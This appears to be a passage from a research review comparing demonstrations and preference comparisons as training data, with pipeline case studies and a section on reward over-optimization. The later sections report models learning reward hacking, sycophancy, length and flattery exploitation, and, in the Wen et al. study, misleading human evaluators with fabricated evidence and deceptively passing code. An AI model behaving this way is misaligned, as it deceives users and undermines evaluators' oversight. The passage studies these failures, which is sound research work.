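One can also buy a small batch of labels and use it to estimate the value of each kind. *Labels or Preferences?* (Dong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) develops a method of this type for a related statistical problem. The goal is to estimate a quantity such as the relationship between cautious wording and politeness in online requests. Two AI models provide free but unreliable guesses of how polite each request is. For any request, the researchers can buy either the true rating or a preference, which shows only which guess is closer to the true rating.

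A fixed budget has to cover both true ratings and preferences, and $\rho$ is now the price of a true rating divided by the price of a preference. The method uses an initial batch of true ratings to predict the variance of the final estimate under different splits, then selects the split with the lowest variance. It can also select which requests to rate, based on their wording and the models' predictions.

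Dong and colleagues prove that some true ratings are usually necessary. If the ratings contain relevant information that the guesses and preferences lack, the variance grows without limit as the share of true ratings approaches zero. A preference shows which guess is closer but not how far off it is, so both guesses could be much too high. Without true ratings, the statistician has nothing to correct them with. The cold start is a similar problem, but it arises because a base model trained only on comparisons has trouble changing how it answers.

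They also derive a condition for when to buy preferences. Let $e_3$ measure how much of the information relevant to the estimate is available from the guesses alone, $e_2$ the amount available after adding a preference, and $e_1$ the amount available with the true rating. If the requests to label are chosen at random, the best split includes some preferences whenever

$$\rho > \frac{e_1 - e_3}{e_2 - e_3}.$$

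The right-hand side is the information gained from a true rating divided by the information gained from a preference. With invented values of $e_1 = 10$, $e_2 = 4$ and $e_3 = 2$, a true rating adds four times as much information as a preference. If a true rating costs five times as much, some of the budget should go to preferences. The condition doesn't determine how many to buy, so the method also calculates the variance for each split.

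The researchers tested the method on simulated data and on 5,512 requests from Stack Exchange and Wikipedia that people had rated for politeness. At the same budget, the method gave narrower confidence intervals than buying only true ratings, and the intervals contained the correct value about as often as they should. The researchers calculated the preferences from the true ratings rather than collecting them from people, so the test left out the mistakes that people make when comparing answers.

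Dong and colleagues' method can't yet divide a budget for training a language model. It treats a true rating as the correct answer, while a demonstration is one of many possible good answers. A true rating also shows which guess is closer, so the preference comes at no extra cost, but a demonstration doesn't show which of two other answers a labeler would prefer. Dong and colleagues can calculate the variance of each split from a formula, whereas a developer has to train and test a model to find out how good a split is.

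## In full training pipelines, which data deserves the credit?

Accounts of full training pipelines usually report a further, sometimes large, gain from preference optimization after SFT. They rarely show that the comparisons caused the gain, because the two stages also differ in how much data they use, who produced it and which prompts it covers. In one set of experiments with machine-made labels, better demonstrations accounted for nearly all of the gain.

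### InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to write demonstrations, rank answers and judge the finished models. On prompts from customers whose data was not used in training, the contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85 percent of the time, and to those of an SFT model of the same size 73 percent of the time. Contractors who had produced no training data had similar preferences, so the result does not depend on labelers favoring a model they had helped to train.

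Demonstrations had already made a big difference, though. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0. Labelers preferred the FLAN model's answers to the SFT model's only 30 percent of the time, and the T0 model's only 27 percent, even though the SFT model was trained on demonstrations for fewer than 13,000 prompts.

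These win rates are hard to convert into shares of credit. Labelers preferred InstructGPT 71 percent of the time to GPT-3 given a carefully chosen introductory prompt, which suggests that the prompted GPT-3 is about as good as the SFT model. But when labelers compared the two directly, the SFT model did better.

The demonstrations and rankings also covered different prompts:

| Source of training prompts | SFT | Reward model | Reinforcement learning |
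|---|---|---|---|
| Labelers | 11,295 | 6,623 | 0 |
| Customers | 1,430 | 26,584 | 31,144 |
| Customers' share | 11% | 80% | 100% |

The test prompts also came from customers, so some of InstructGPT's advantage over the SFT model may come from training on prompts that better matched the test. Those prompts would have helped the SFT model too if labelers had written answers to them.

The SFT examples were also less varied than their number suggests, because the researchers built several of them from a single instruction by inserting different sets of worked examples. The demonstrations for labelers' own prompts were short, with a median of 18 tokens, compared with 39 for customers' prompts. Short answers suit some tasks, such as classification, but teach a model little about writing a detailed reply. The rankings, by contrast, gave the reward model between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs.

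Reinforcement learning also used about 12 times as much compute as SFT, and in the final version the researchers mixed in pretraining text. The text had little effect on labelers' preferences, but no SFT model received the same amount of additional training.

Each kind of label also contributed to the other's results. The researchers used the reward model to choose the final SFT model, as Nakano and colleagues did for WebGPT, so comparisons improved the baseline. Demonstrations also improved the comparisons, because most of the answers that labelers ranked came from SFT models.

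### Llama 2 and Llama 3

Meta spent a much smaller share of its annotation effort on demonstrations. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) report in *LLAMA 2* that they began with millions of public instruction examples, but the model improved notably when they used several thousand better ones from their vendors instead. They stopped collecting demonstrations at 27,540 but went on to gather 1,418,091 comparisons, about 51 for every demonstration. Even if a demonstration cost four times as much as a comparison, demonstrations would have made up only about 7 percent of the spending.

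They decided to shift their effort after checking 180 examples by hand. For each one, they compared the annotator's answer with one from the SFT model and found that the model's answers were often competitive. More annotator-written answers of the same quality therefore seemed unlikely to help much.

This check was quick and cheap, but it did not test the two kinds of data against each other. The researchers did not report training a model on another batch of demonstrations that cost as much as the comparisons. They had also found that data from different vendors could produce markedly different models, so demonstrations from better writers might still have improved the model.

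Many members of Touvron's team initially preferred demonstrations because each one contains more information. The team came to believe that SFT could do no better than the annotators' own writing. In their view, even skilled annotators vary a lot in how they write but are more consistent when they compare answers. Over successive versions of the chat model, the worst answers gradually disappeared.

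The reward models' accuracy was also still improving with more comparisons when the project ended. Touvron and colleagues expected better reward models to improve the chat model too, but they give no figure for how much another batch of comparisons would have helped.

Credit is harder to assign for the smaller Llama 2 models because of how they were trained. Through the fourth version, Meta used only rejection sampling and trained the smaller models on the best answers from the 70-billion-parameter model rather than on their own. Their improvement therefore came partly from comparisons and partly from imitating a stronger model.

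Meta combined the two kinds of data even more closely for Llama 3 (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). It ran six rounds of post-training and collected new preference data in each. It trained a reward model on the comparisons, used it to select model-written answers for SFT, and then ran DPO on recent comparisons. Annotators could also edit the answer they preferred.

Each round therefore used preference data twice, first to choose SFT answers and then for DPO. Someone who compared the models before and after DPO would credit SFT with everything the first use had contributed, so the name of a training stage doesn't reliably show which labels a developer paid for.

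### The case for demonstrations

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) showed that a model can perform well after fine-tuning on a small set of good demonstrations. The researchers fine-tuned a LLaMA model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 carefully selected prompts and answers, without any preference training. Most of the examples came from online forums and how-to articles, and the researchers wrote 200 themselves. Human evaluators compared answers to 300 prompts and judged LIMA's at least as good as those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, 65 percent of the time. Against GPT-4, the figure was 43 percent.

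These percentages include ties, and the models had different pretraining. Much of LIMA's success may come from its base model, LLaMA. The experiment shows that a strong base model needs few demonstrations to become a useful assistant. It can't show how much comparisons would have added, because the researchers did not train LIMA on any.

Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) raise a more direct challenge in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*. They noticed that open developers often used answers from GPT-3.5 for SFT but had the stronger GPT-4 make the comparisons, so a gain after the second stage might come from GPT-4's greater ability rather than from the use of comparisons.

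To test this, they trained several families of base models on about 46,000 prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. The two-stage recipes used a tenth of the prompts for SFT and the rest for DPO, while the other recipes used all of them for SFT. The table summarizes the results with GPT-4 as the stronger model.

| First 10% of prompts | Other 90% of prompts | Result |
|---|---|---|
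| GPT-3.5's answers | GPT-3.5's answers | Baseline |
| GPT-3.5's answers | GPT-4's comparisons | Usually much better, by over 10 points in some cases |
| GPT-4's answers | GPT-4's answers | As good as the second row, or better |
| GPT-4's answers | GPT-4's comparisons | Little or no better than the third row |

The third row shows that better answers could achieve the same result as the second row without preference optimization, although the second row alone makes preference optimization look very effective. The pattern was similar when Anthropic's Claude replaced GPT-4.

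The test conditions should have favored comparisons. The model that made the comparisons also judged the finished models, using the same instructions, on 805 prompts from the AlpacaEval benchmark. Each training pair also included an answer from the SFT teacher, since this worked better than two answers from the model being trained.

Sharma and colleagues explain the result with a simulation in which a model chooses among 100 actions of different quality. A strong teacher usually picks actions around the 80th percentile, while a weak student picks ones around the 40th. They trained one policy to imitate 500,000 of the teacher's choices and another on 500,000 correctly labeled comparisons between the student's choices. The imitating policy did better because the student rarely tried the best actions, so the comparisons contained little evidence about them.

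The base model mattered too. After DPO, Llama 7B had a win rate of 45 percent when trained on pairs of its own answers and 48 percent when trained on pairs from the stronger Mistral 7B. Mistral reached 71 percent with its own pairs and 69 percent with Llama's. Changing the base model therefore shifted the win rate by more than 20 points, compared with at most 3 for changing the source of the pairs. A better base model can make a pipeline's preference data look more valuable than it is.

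Sharma and colleagues warn against applying their findings directly to human labels. People may lack the time, knowledge or incentive to write detailed answers, but still prefer such answers when they see them. The short demonstrations for InstructGPT fit this explanation. A language model can easily write a good answer, and doing so can take less computing than reading and comparing two long ones. The experiment therefore weakens the case for buying comparisons from a language model more than the case for buying them from people.

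### Scores at each stage of open recipes

Tülu 3, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2024, was trained with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards. In tests by Geng and colleagues, training on its original preference data raised the SFT model's average score by 5.8 points. The SFT answers and the preference pairs came from different sources, so, as with the gains Sharma and colleagues studied, it is unclear how much of the improvement came from using preference comparisons and how much from the change in source.

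The institute's later Olmo 3 models follow the same sequence. Think models write out their reasoning before answering, while Instruct models answer directly. The table gives scores from *Olmo 3* for the 7-billion-parameter versions. The averages are simple means of all the scores the developers list for each model.

| Model and test | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
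| Instruct, average of 20 tests | 43.2 | 50.0 | 53.3 |
| Instruct, competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 6.7 | 23.5 | 44.3 |
| Instruct, programming (LiveCodeBench) | 20.0 | 18.8 | 29.5 |
| Instruct, factual questions (PopQA) | 16.5 | 20.7 | 14.1 |
| Instruct, chat (AlpacaEval) | 21.8 | 43.3 | 40.9 |
| Think, average of 17 tests | 62.2 | 64.3 | 67.1 |
| Think, precise instructions (IFEval) | 77.9 | 75.9 | 88.2 |

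On average, DPO added 6.9 points to the Instruct model and 2.2 to the Think model. Reinforcement learning then added about 3 points to each. The table starts after SFT, so it doesn't measure how much the demonstrations contributed.

The developers also tested the stages of the Think model separately by running reinforcement learning on both the SFT model and the DPO model. The results are averages over ten tests.

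| | Without DPO | With DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Without reinforcement learning | 70.1 | 72.7 |
| With reinforcement learning | 71.9 | 74.1 |

DPO added 2.6 points without reinforcement learning and 2.2 with it. Reinforcement learning added 1.8 points without DPO and 1.4 with it, so their gains partly overlapped. In an ordinary stage-by-stage table, DPO would get 2.6 of the 4.0 points and reinforcement learning the remaining 1.4. The Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages each stage's contribution over every possible order, would give them 2.4 and 1.6. Each score comes from a single run, so differences this small could be partly noise.

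This experiment is better evidence for the DPO stage than a before-and-after score, because it shows that later training did not erase the benefit. But it doesn't show what the same effort would have achieved if it had gone into more demonstrations.

### Why a stage's gain is not a data type's gain

One reason is that the stages use very different amounts of data. The Olmo 3 Instruct model trained on about 2.15 million SFT prompts and 260,000 preference prompts. It started from the Think SFT model, which had already trained on about 2.27 million examples. In an intermediate test, starting from that model raised the Instruct model's average after SFT from 44.5 to 47.8. By the time DPO began, a few thousand more demonstrations would have been a tiny addition, while the first preference pairs were a new kind of data.

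The developers deliberately included instruction data and written-out reasoning in a late phase of pretraining, so even the base model had been trained on demonstrations. They also trained some versions by skipping the SFT stage and applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model. These versions improved strongly at mathematics, but skipping SFT did not remove the influence of demonstrations.

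The SFT and DPO answers also come from different models. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 generated the reasoning in the Think model's SFT data, while Qwen3 32B generated the preferred answers for DPO. A gain from DPO could therefore have come from learning what Qwen3 does well, much as GPT-4's comparisons passed on some of its ability in the experiment by Sharma and colleagues.

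The Think model's developers tried SFT on the same preferred answers, and the result rules out the simplest version of this explanation. SFT lowered an early version's average on ten tests from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO raised it to 72.9. Qwen3, which wrote the preferred answers, averaged 83.2, so imitating a much higher-scoring model made the student worse. The developers suspect that Qwen3's answers were weaker than the reasoning already in the SFT data.

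This result seems to conflict with that of Sharma and colleagues, who found that comparisons added little after SFT on strong answers. The contrast in quality between paired answers may explain part of the difference. The Olmo 3 developers paired Qwen3 32B's answers with those of a far smaller model, which averaged only 35.1. But Sharma and colleagues also paired a strong teacher's answers with weaker ones, so contrast can't be the whole explanation. The experiments also used different base models and tests, and the Olmo 3 control covered only the Think model, not the Instruct model, which had the larger gain.

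How the developer builds the pairs can change the apparent value of comparisons by several points. In early tests of the Instruct model, the average after SFT was 51.9, and each of these sets of preference data produced a different result:

| Preference data | Average after DPO | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from newer models, judged by GPT-4.1 | 55.4 | 3.5 |
| The same method, with weak models included and the worst answer rejected | 57.4 | 5.5 |
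| Large model's answers preferred to small model's | 57.6 | 5.7 |
| The last two combined | 60.4 | 8.5 |

The developers think the first set did poorly because nearly all of its answers were good, leaving too little contrast between them. Testing only that set would have made comparisons seem less than half as valuable as they were in the final recipe.

The source of the pairs also affects habits that these tests don't measure. Blank and colleagues found that Olmo 3 gave in to users' mistaken objections more often after DPO. They also trained the SFT model separately on the two main kinds of DPO data. The model was less likely to agree wrongly after training on pairs judged by GPT than after training on pairs based only on model size. This change depends so much on how the developer made the comparisons that blaming comparisons in general would be misleading.

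The choice of tests can reverse a conclusion. A reader who saw only the Instruct model's programming score would credit only reinforcement learning, while one who saw only its chat score would credit only DPO. Neither stage improves every skill. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) measured how well Olmo 3 could tell sound descriptions of research methods from incoherent ones. The score fell from 0.44 after SFT to 0.39 after DPO, then rose to 0.61 with reinforcement learning. A similar score for detecting made-up statistics stayed between 0.02 and 0.06 throughout.

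The results also depend on the judge, especially if it favors long answers or a certain style. Meta's own reward models rated Llama 2 more favorably against ChatGPT than GPT-4 did, although GPT-4 still gave the final version a win rate above 60 percent. In a human evaluation on other prompts, the largest model won 36 percent of comparisons and tied 31.5 percent, so it won about 53 percent of those that weren't ties. A developer who relied on the reward models alone would have overestimated the value of the data used to train them.

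Preference data often rewards length too. In a fifth of Olmo 3's unfiltered pairs, the preferred answer was more than 500 tokens longer than the rejected one. For chat, the developers kept only pairs whose answers differed in length by at most 100 tokens. The resulting model scored lower on mathematics after DPO, but the team almost always preferred its shorter answers in informal tests.

The model trained on the filtered pairs scored lower than the other model after DPO but did better overall after reinforcement learning, so the DPO scores alone would have made the filtering look like a mistake. The developers suggest that shorter answers made better use of the limited space available in the next stage.

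### An ablation that would separate them

A developer who wants to know what to buy needs a different comparison from the one in most pipeline reports. With model quality $Q(n_D, n_C)$ and prices $c_D$ and $c_C$ defined as before, a report that gives scores before and after preference optimization measures

$$G_{\text{stage}} = Q(n_D, n_C) - Q(n_D, 0).$$

The advantage of comparisons over spending the same money on more demonstrations is

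$$G_{\text{purchase}} = Q(n_D, n_C) - Q\!\left(n_D + \frac{c_C}{c_D}\,n_C,\; 0\right).$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model scores 60 after SFT and 68 after further training on 9,000 comparisons. If a demonstration costs three times as much as a comparison, the same money would buy 3,000 more demonstrations. If those raised the score to 66, the comparisons would have added 8 points to the SFT score, but only 2 points more than spending the same money on demonstrations.

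Wu and colleagues' book experiment comes close to this design. A modern version would start with one base model and a shared set of demonstrations, then randomly split new prompts into two groups with equal annotation budgets. The same labelers would write answers to the prompts in one group and, for each prompt in the other, compare the model's answers with each other. The researchers would tune both models with equal care and repeat each run several times.

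Two more models would help explain the result. The researchers would train one with SFT on the answers labelers preferred, to test whether the comparisons added anything beyond the text of those answers. They would train the other further on the original demonstrations, using as much compute as preference optimization, to measure the effect of extra training alone.

All the models would then go through the same reinforcement learning, and the researchers would test them before and after it. New labelers would judge pairs of answers without knowing which model wrote which, and some pairs would be matched for length. The researchers would choose the benchmarks in advance.

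The experiment should include a second group of writers with more expertise and more time, and count their higher pay against the budget. If comparisons did better than ordinary demonstrations but worse than the experts', the gains in earlier pipelines would be due more to weak writing than to any general advantage of comparisons. Meta's check of 180 answers could not distinguish these two explanations, because it covered only the writers Meta had already hired.

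## Are comparisons easier for a model to exploit?

Comparisons are easier to exploit than demonstrations when the developer optimizes hard against them. Preference optimization favors whatever the comparisons seem to reward, including answers that score well only because labelers made a mistake or the reward model learned the wrong pattern. SFT trains the model to imitate fixed answers, so it doesn't search for such weaknesses. But mild optimization usually does little harm, and the risk also depends on the number and quality of the comparisons.

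### How a small error grows

If labelers slightly prefer answers that agree with the user, even when the user is wrong, a reward model trained on their comparisons learns to score agreement a little higher. Preference optimization then makes agreeing answers more common. Reward models can also pick up quirks by accident. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes one that gave high scores to answers containing apologies.

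Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how much optimization can magnify such a preference. Sycophancy is their term for agreeing with a user's false belief. Let $p$ be the share of the reference model's answers to a prompt that agree with the false belief, and $p^*$ the share under the best policy. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the agreeing answers and $m_0$ the average over the answers that correct the user. The formula for the best policy then gives

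$$p^* - p = \frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z(x)}.$$

Suppose the reference model agrees 20 percent of the time and every agreeing answer scores 0.2 points more than every correction. Under the Bradley–Terry model, labelers with this preference would choose the agreeing answer only 55 percent of the time. The best policy agrees 23 percent of the time with $\beta = 1$, 65 percent with $\beta = 0.1$, and 93 percent with $\beta = 0.05$.

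SFT would not magnify the error in this way. If demonstrators agree with a false belief in 20 percent of their answers, a policy that imitates them perfectly also agrees 20 percent of the time. In the section-heading experiment by Geng and colleagues, SFT likewise moved the model toward the examples, while DPO moved it far past them. SFT loses this protection if the developer uses a reward model to choose the answers to imitate, as in rejection sampling, because the developer is then selecting for high scores.

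The formula also implies that optimization makes the model less sycophantic when corrections score higher than agreement, because $m_1 - m_0$ is then negative.

### Measuring over-optimization

Finding the point at which optimization starts to do harm would take a very large number of human judgments, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the labelers with a 6-billion-parameter reward model. They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on most of these comparisons. They then optimized a policy against the smaller models and treated the large model's scores as the answers' true quality.

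True quality rose at first and then fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the initial one. The true reward, measured from a starting value of zero, followed one law for best-of-n and another for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

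Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that the researchers fitted separately for each method, and $\beta$ no longer denotes the strength of the KL penalty. A larger $\alpha$ means faster improvement, and a larger $\beta$ means over-optimization sets in sooner.

For best-of-n, the KL divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so $n$ determines the distance. The true reward peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and returns to zero at twice that distance. The table uses invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.3$.

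| Answers drawn ($n$) | Distance ($d$) | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.80 |
| 43 | 1.67 | 0.83 (peak) |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.66 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.16 |
| About 180,000 | 3.33 | 0 |

Drawing four answers gives 73 percent of the largest possible gain, and drawing 16 gives about 96 percent. With these values, best-of-n would do more harm than good only if a developer drew far more answers than is practical. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n law using data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and confirmed its predictions up to $n = 60{,}000$.

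In reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and falls to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. The policy also moves much farther from its starting point than best-of-n does for the same improvement, so a distance that is harmful for best-of-n may be harmless for reinforcement learning. At equal learned scores instead of equal distances, the two methods looked more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak in true reward.

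One of the test prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The table shows the answer a small reward model picked from increasingly large sets.

| Answers drawn | Selected answer | Learned score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A confused passage about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

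The search found the right answer at $n = 10$ and then replaced it with one that the reward model wrongly scored higher. Results on single prompts are erratic, as the pothole's high true score shows, and the laws describe averages over many prompts.

Random errors in the scores can't fully explain the fall in true quality. Suppose that the learned score is the true score plus independent noise, that both have an average of zero, and that both follow a normal distribution. The expected true score of an answer with learned score $s$ is then

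$$\mathbb{E}[\text{true score}\mid s] = s\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}.$$

If the two variances are equal, the true score still rises, but only half as much as the learned score. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the decline to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the reward model may keep rewarding length after extra words have stopped helping.

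### More comparisons make the score harder to exploit

Budget size matters because a reward model trained on few comparisons is easier to exploit. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, reward models of every size learned almost nothing from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Above that number, more comparisons led to better answers and less over-optimization.

Repeating the same comparisons barely helped. A reward model's loss on test pairs was 0.686 after one pass through 2,000 comparisons and 0.684 after four, barely better than the 0.693 from random guessing. One pass through 8,000 different comparisons lowered the loss to 0.655. A developer therefore has to buy new labels to get past the threshold, which may differ for other models and tasks.

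Gao and colleagues don't give a formula for how the peak moves with the number of comparisons, because $\alpha$ and $\beta$ changed less regularly with the amount of data than with the reward model's size. If extra comparisons lowered $\beta$ from 0.3 to 0.2 in the invented example and left $\alpha$ at 1, the best $n$ would rise from 43 to about 1,400, and the true reward at the peak would be 50 percent higher. A larger reward model, which needs more computing but no more labels, can also reduce over-optimization.

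Policy size mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but both peaked at almost the same distance. The researchers warn that their laws may not hold for models capable enough to manipulate the reward model deliberately.

The experiments also treat the large reward model's judgments as correct. They measure how far a reward model departs from its labelers, but not how far the labelers depart from the truth. More comparisons can correct the first kind of error, but if the labelers share a bias, the reward model will learn that bias more accurately.

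### DPO can over-optimize too

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit and usually works from a fixed set of answers, so it might seem safer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, on summaries of Reddit posts. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters at seven strengths of the KL constraint and used GPT-4 to judge the results.

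All three methods over-optimized. As the constraint loosened, win rates rose and then fell, and the reinforcement-learning law from Gao and colleagues fitted the pattern well. The smallest model was the most vulnerable, while the largest showed little or no over-optimization with IPO. The 2026 survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* likewise describes over-optimization as consistent across training methods and model sizes.

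With a loose constraint, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter models did best after training on a quarter of the data and then got worse. A developer who stopped there would have left three quarters of the comparisons they paid for unused. A tighter constraint would make better use of the data.

This happens partly because DPO can make both the chosen and the rejected answer less probable, and its loss does not determine which other answers become more probable. Rafailov and colleagues showed this in a small artificial environment with a single preference pair. After SFT on the preferred sequence, all three methods shifted substantial probability to sequences that were not in the data. DPO can therefore end up favoring answers that no labeler has judged, even without generating new answers during training.

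### Length and flattery

Length is the best-known feature that models exploit. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) found that RLHF on three datasets relied to a surprising extent on making answers longer. But when Rafailov and colleagues added a length penalty to DPO, the model still over-optimized, and it did worse than without the penalty at small distances from the starting model.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, the researchers had a language model rewrite 100 answers to exaggerate that feature while keeping the content as similar as possible. Three people judged each pair, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with the choices of reward models and of language models acting as judges.

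The reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4 percent of cases. On average, people slightly disliked the exaggerated features. The correlation between a feature and their choices was −0.12, compared with +0.36 for a strong reward model. Reward models and people disagreed most over vagueness and jargon, choosing differently more than half the time.

Part of the problem was already in the comparisons used to train the reward models. When only one of two answers contained jargon, people chose the one with jargon 54.4 percent of the time, and when only one used list formatting, they chose the one with lists 65.5 percent of the time. A feature may be more common in preferred answers because the people who use it also write better answers, but a reward model can learn to reward the feature itself.

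Flattery fits this account less well, because the reward models preferred flattering answers about as often as people did. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarizes earlier work attributing sycophancy to human comparisons, in which annotators were more likely to prefer answers that matched a user's beliefs. Meta researchers tested this claim most directly.

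*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) graded how strongly each answer agreed with the user in three sets of human comparisons. HH-RLHF contains crowdworkers' judgments, Chatbot Arena contains votes by users of a public website, and Community Alignment draws on annotators in five countries.

| Dataset | Preferred answer agreed more | Equal | Preferred answer agreed less |
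|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

When one answer agreed with the user more than the other, people chose it about 59 percent of the time in the first two datasets and 52 percent in the third. This preference was often strongest when the user was right and agreement was appropriate. When the user made a false moral or interpersonal claim, people chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one in Chatbot Arena, by 23.4 percentage points, but slightly less often in Community Alignment, by 2.3 points.

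These results weaken the claim that people generally reward flattery, but the comparisons could still teach a model to flatter. A reward model trained mostly on correct claims may learn to reward agreement in general. A small preference can also have a large effect under strong optimization, as the example with a 55 percent preference shows. Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured the preferences in these datasets, not how much flattery each would produce in a trained model.

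Shapira and colleagues tested the link between reward scores and sycophantic behavior. They took factual questions, added cues such as a user suggesting a wrong answer, and had public reward models score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. Agreeing answers scored higher on average for about 30 to 40 percent of the prompts. As $n$ grew, best-of-$n$ sampling made the chosen answers more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the rest. A model trained with PPO was more sycophantic overall than its SFT starting point.

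In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too flattering. The incident is a warning about optimizing for approval, but feedback on a deployed product often comes from its users, whose preferences may differ from those of paid annotators following written instructions.

### Can training mislead the evaluators?

Exploitation is harder to detect if the people who test the model share the weaknesses of the people who labeled its training data. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this problem in two tasks with known correct answers. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote programs.

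The researchers used SFT to train an initial model for each task, then optimized it with PPO. For the story questions, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's evaluations of arguments and one on Chatbot Arena comparisons. For programming, the reward depended on whether the program passed the two simplest tests. Evaluators had three minutes for each story question and ten for each program, and did not know which version of the model produced the output.

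| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, evaluations of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, Chatbot Arena comparisons | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Evaluators approved more of the model's outputs after it was trained, but correctness hardly improved in any of the three cases. The evaluators put in no less effort than before, using the full three minutes on the story questions and spending slightly longer on the programs.

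The optimized models argued for wrong answers more consistently and invented more convincing evidence. Their programs were harder to read and often passed every test an evaluator wrote. In one case, such a program passed only 26.8 percent of the benchmark's own tests, while the initial model's program passed 58.3 percent but was easier to recognize as wrong.

However, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report serious problems with that paper's training setup. The policy received only the beginning of each story, and in 86 to 88 percent of cases this excerpt lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward model received none of the story, so it could score arguments only on how plausible they sounded. About a third of the programming problems were also cut short.

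The team repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward model, first in roughly the original setup. The learned score rose and accuracy fell slightly, as in the original paper. They then switched to the newer Llama 3.1, gave both models the full story, and made other changes, such as letting the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent. When they used Llama 3.1 with the same text missing as in the original paper, accuracy stayed near chance, although it no longer fell as the score rose.

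Wen's team told Chandna and colleagues that it had restricted the information deliberately, because human judges in earlier work had not seen the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other aids and that the paper did not mention the restriction. Chandna's team did not repeat the human evaluations, the programming task or the training with the other reward model.

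The correction makes the original result a poor estimate of how often ordinary RLHF misleads people. The result still shows what can happen when a judge can't check the facts and the policy has little chance of being right. A developer who gives labelers three minutes and no access to the source may create similar conditions without meaning to.

### What the defenses cost

The KL penalty requires no labels but can limit how much the policy improves. Gao and colleagues found that, in their setup, it worked much like stopping early. It kept the policy closer to its starting point, but at any given distance the true score was no better than without the penalty. They caution that this result may depend on the training settings.

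Stopping early can require more annotation, because the developer can't tell when to stop from the learned score, which keeps rising. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends checking the final system with fresh human judgments and other tests. If labelers compare 400 pairs of answers, the measured win rate has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. At the WebGPT rate of ten minutes per comparison, this takes 67 hours for every version tested. The timing doesn't have to be exact, because the curve is fairly flat near its peak. In the best-of-n example, stopping at $n = 16$ instead of 43 gives up only about 4 percent of the gain.

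Fresh comparisons let the reward model learn from the kinds of answers the policy now produces. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit of dividing reinforcement learning into $k$ equal stages, with a new reward model for each. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same and the distances add up, the final true reward rises by

$$\beta\, d \log k.$$

With $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0.3$ and $d = 10$, a single stage gives a true reward of 3.1. Two stages give 5.2, three give 6.4 and four give 7.3, so each stage adds less than the previous one. The formula assumes that every reward model is equally good, which may not hold if the stages share a fixed budget. A developer who divided 10,000 comparisons among eight stages would have 1,250 new ones for each, below the threshold of about 2,000 that Gao and colleagues found.

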